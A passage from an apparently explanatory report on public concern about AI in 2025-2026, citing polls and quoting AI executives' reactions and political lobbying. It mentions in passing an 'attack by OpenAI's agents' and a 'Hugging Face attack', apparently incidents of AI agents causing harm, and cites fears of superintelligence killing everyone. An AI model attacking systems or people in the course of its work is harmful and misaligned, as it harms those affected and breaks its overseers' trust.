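This similarity suggests that purely American causes, such as Trump's comments or disputes over data centres in American towns, cannot explain most of the concern. It doesn't show that the executives caused it, because news of the Hugging Face attack and films about killer robots also reached other countries. The poll also had no earlier round in any of the six countries to compare it with. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern after a week of warnings about AI, but the possible causes of that rise are the same as in America.

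More than 80% of people in China held optimistic views of AI, compared with 39% of Americans, according to a 2025 Stanford report cited by Axios. AI leaders' statements circulate around the world, so their effect must depend partly on what people already think of AI, technology companies and their own government.

### How executives reacted to AI's unpopularity

In January 2026, Huang said on a podcast that the backlash against AI had been "extremely hurtful" and blamed "doomers" for spreading a negative narrative, Futurism reported. In February, Altman said the public's embrace of AI felt "sort of surprisingly slow" given what the technology could do. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, had written the previous autumn that it "cracks me up" to hear people call AI underwhelming.

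Huang's explanation accounts for only part of the public's unease. In the Economist/YouGov poll of May and June, 65% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, but only 22% accepted Yudkowsky's claim that superintelligence would kill everyone. So at least 43% thought AI was advancing too quickly without accepting the doomers' central claim, though doomers may still have influenced some of them in a milder way.

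Gallup found that the share of Americans who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% between 2024 and 2026, while the share who thought it did more harm than good rose sharply in the second of those years. Views worsened fastest among young adults, most of whom use chatbots. Altman seems to have been surprised because he assumed people would welcome AI if they understood what it could do. Gallup's trends don't support that assumption, though in Chapman's survey, people who used AI a lot worried about it less.

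Axios reported that by March 2026 AI chief executives felt lost and divided over how to offer a more uplifting message until AI did more than write code or threaten jobs. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained that the executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investor Marc Andreessen put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation, according to Birnbaum.

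Altman's message changed later in the year. Kommersant's *63% американцев верят в вероятность ИИ-апокалипсиса* (2026) reports that in September he endorsed Amodei's call to slow down and said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns. By 1 December he was promising a "new renaissance", one day after publishing an essay about keeping humanity in control. He may have been responding to public opinion, to the attack by OpenAI's agents, or to investors.
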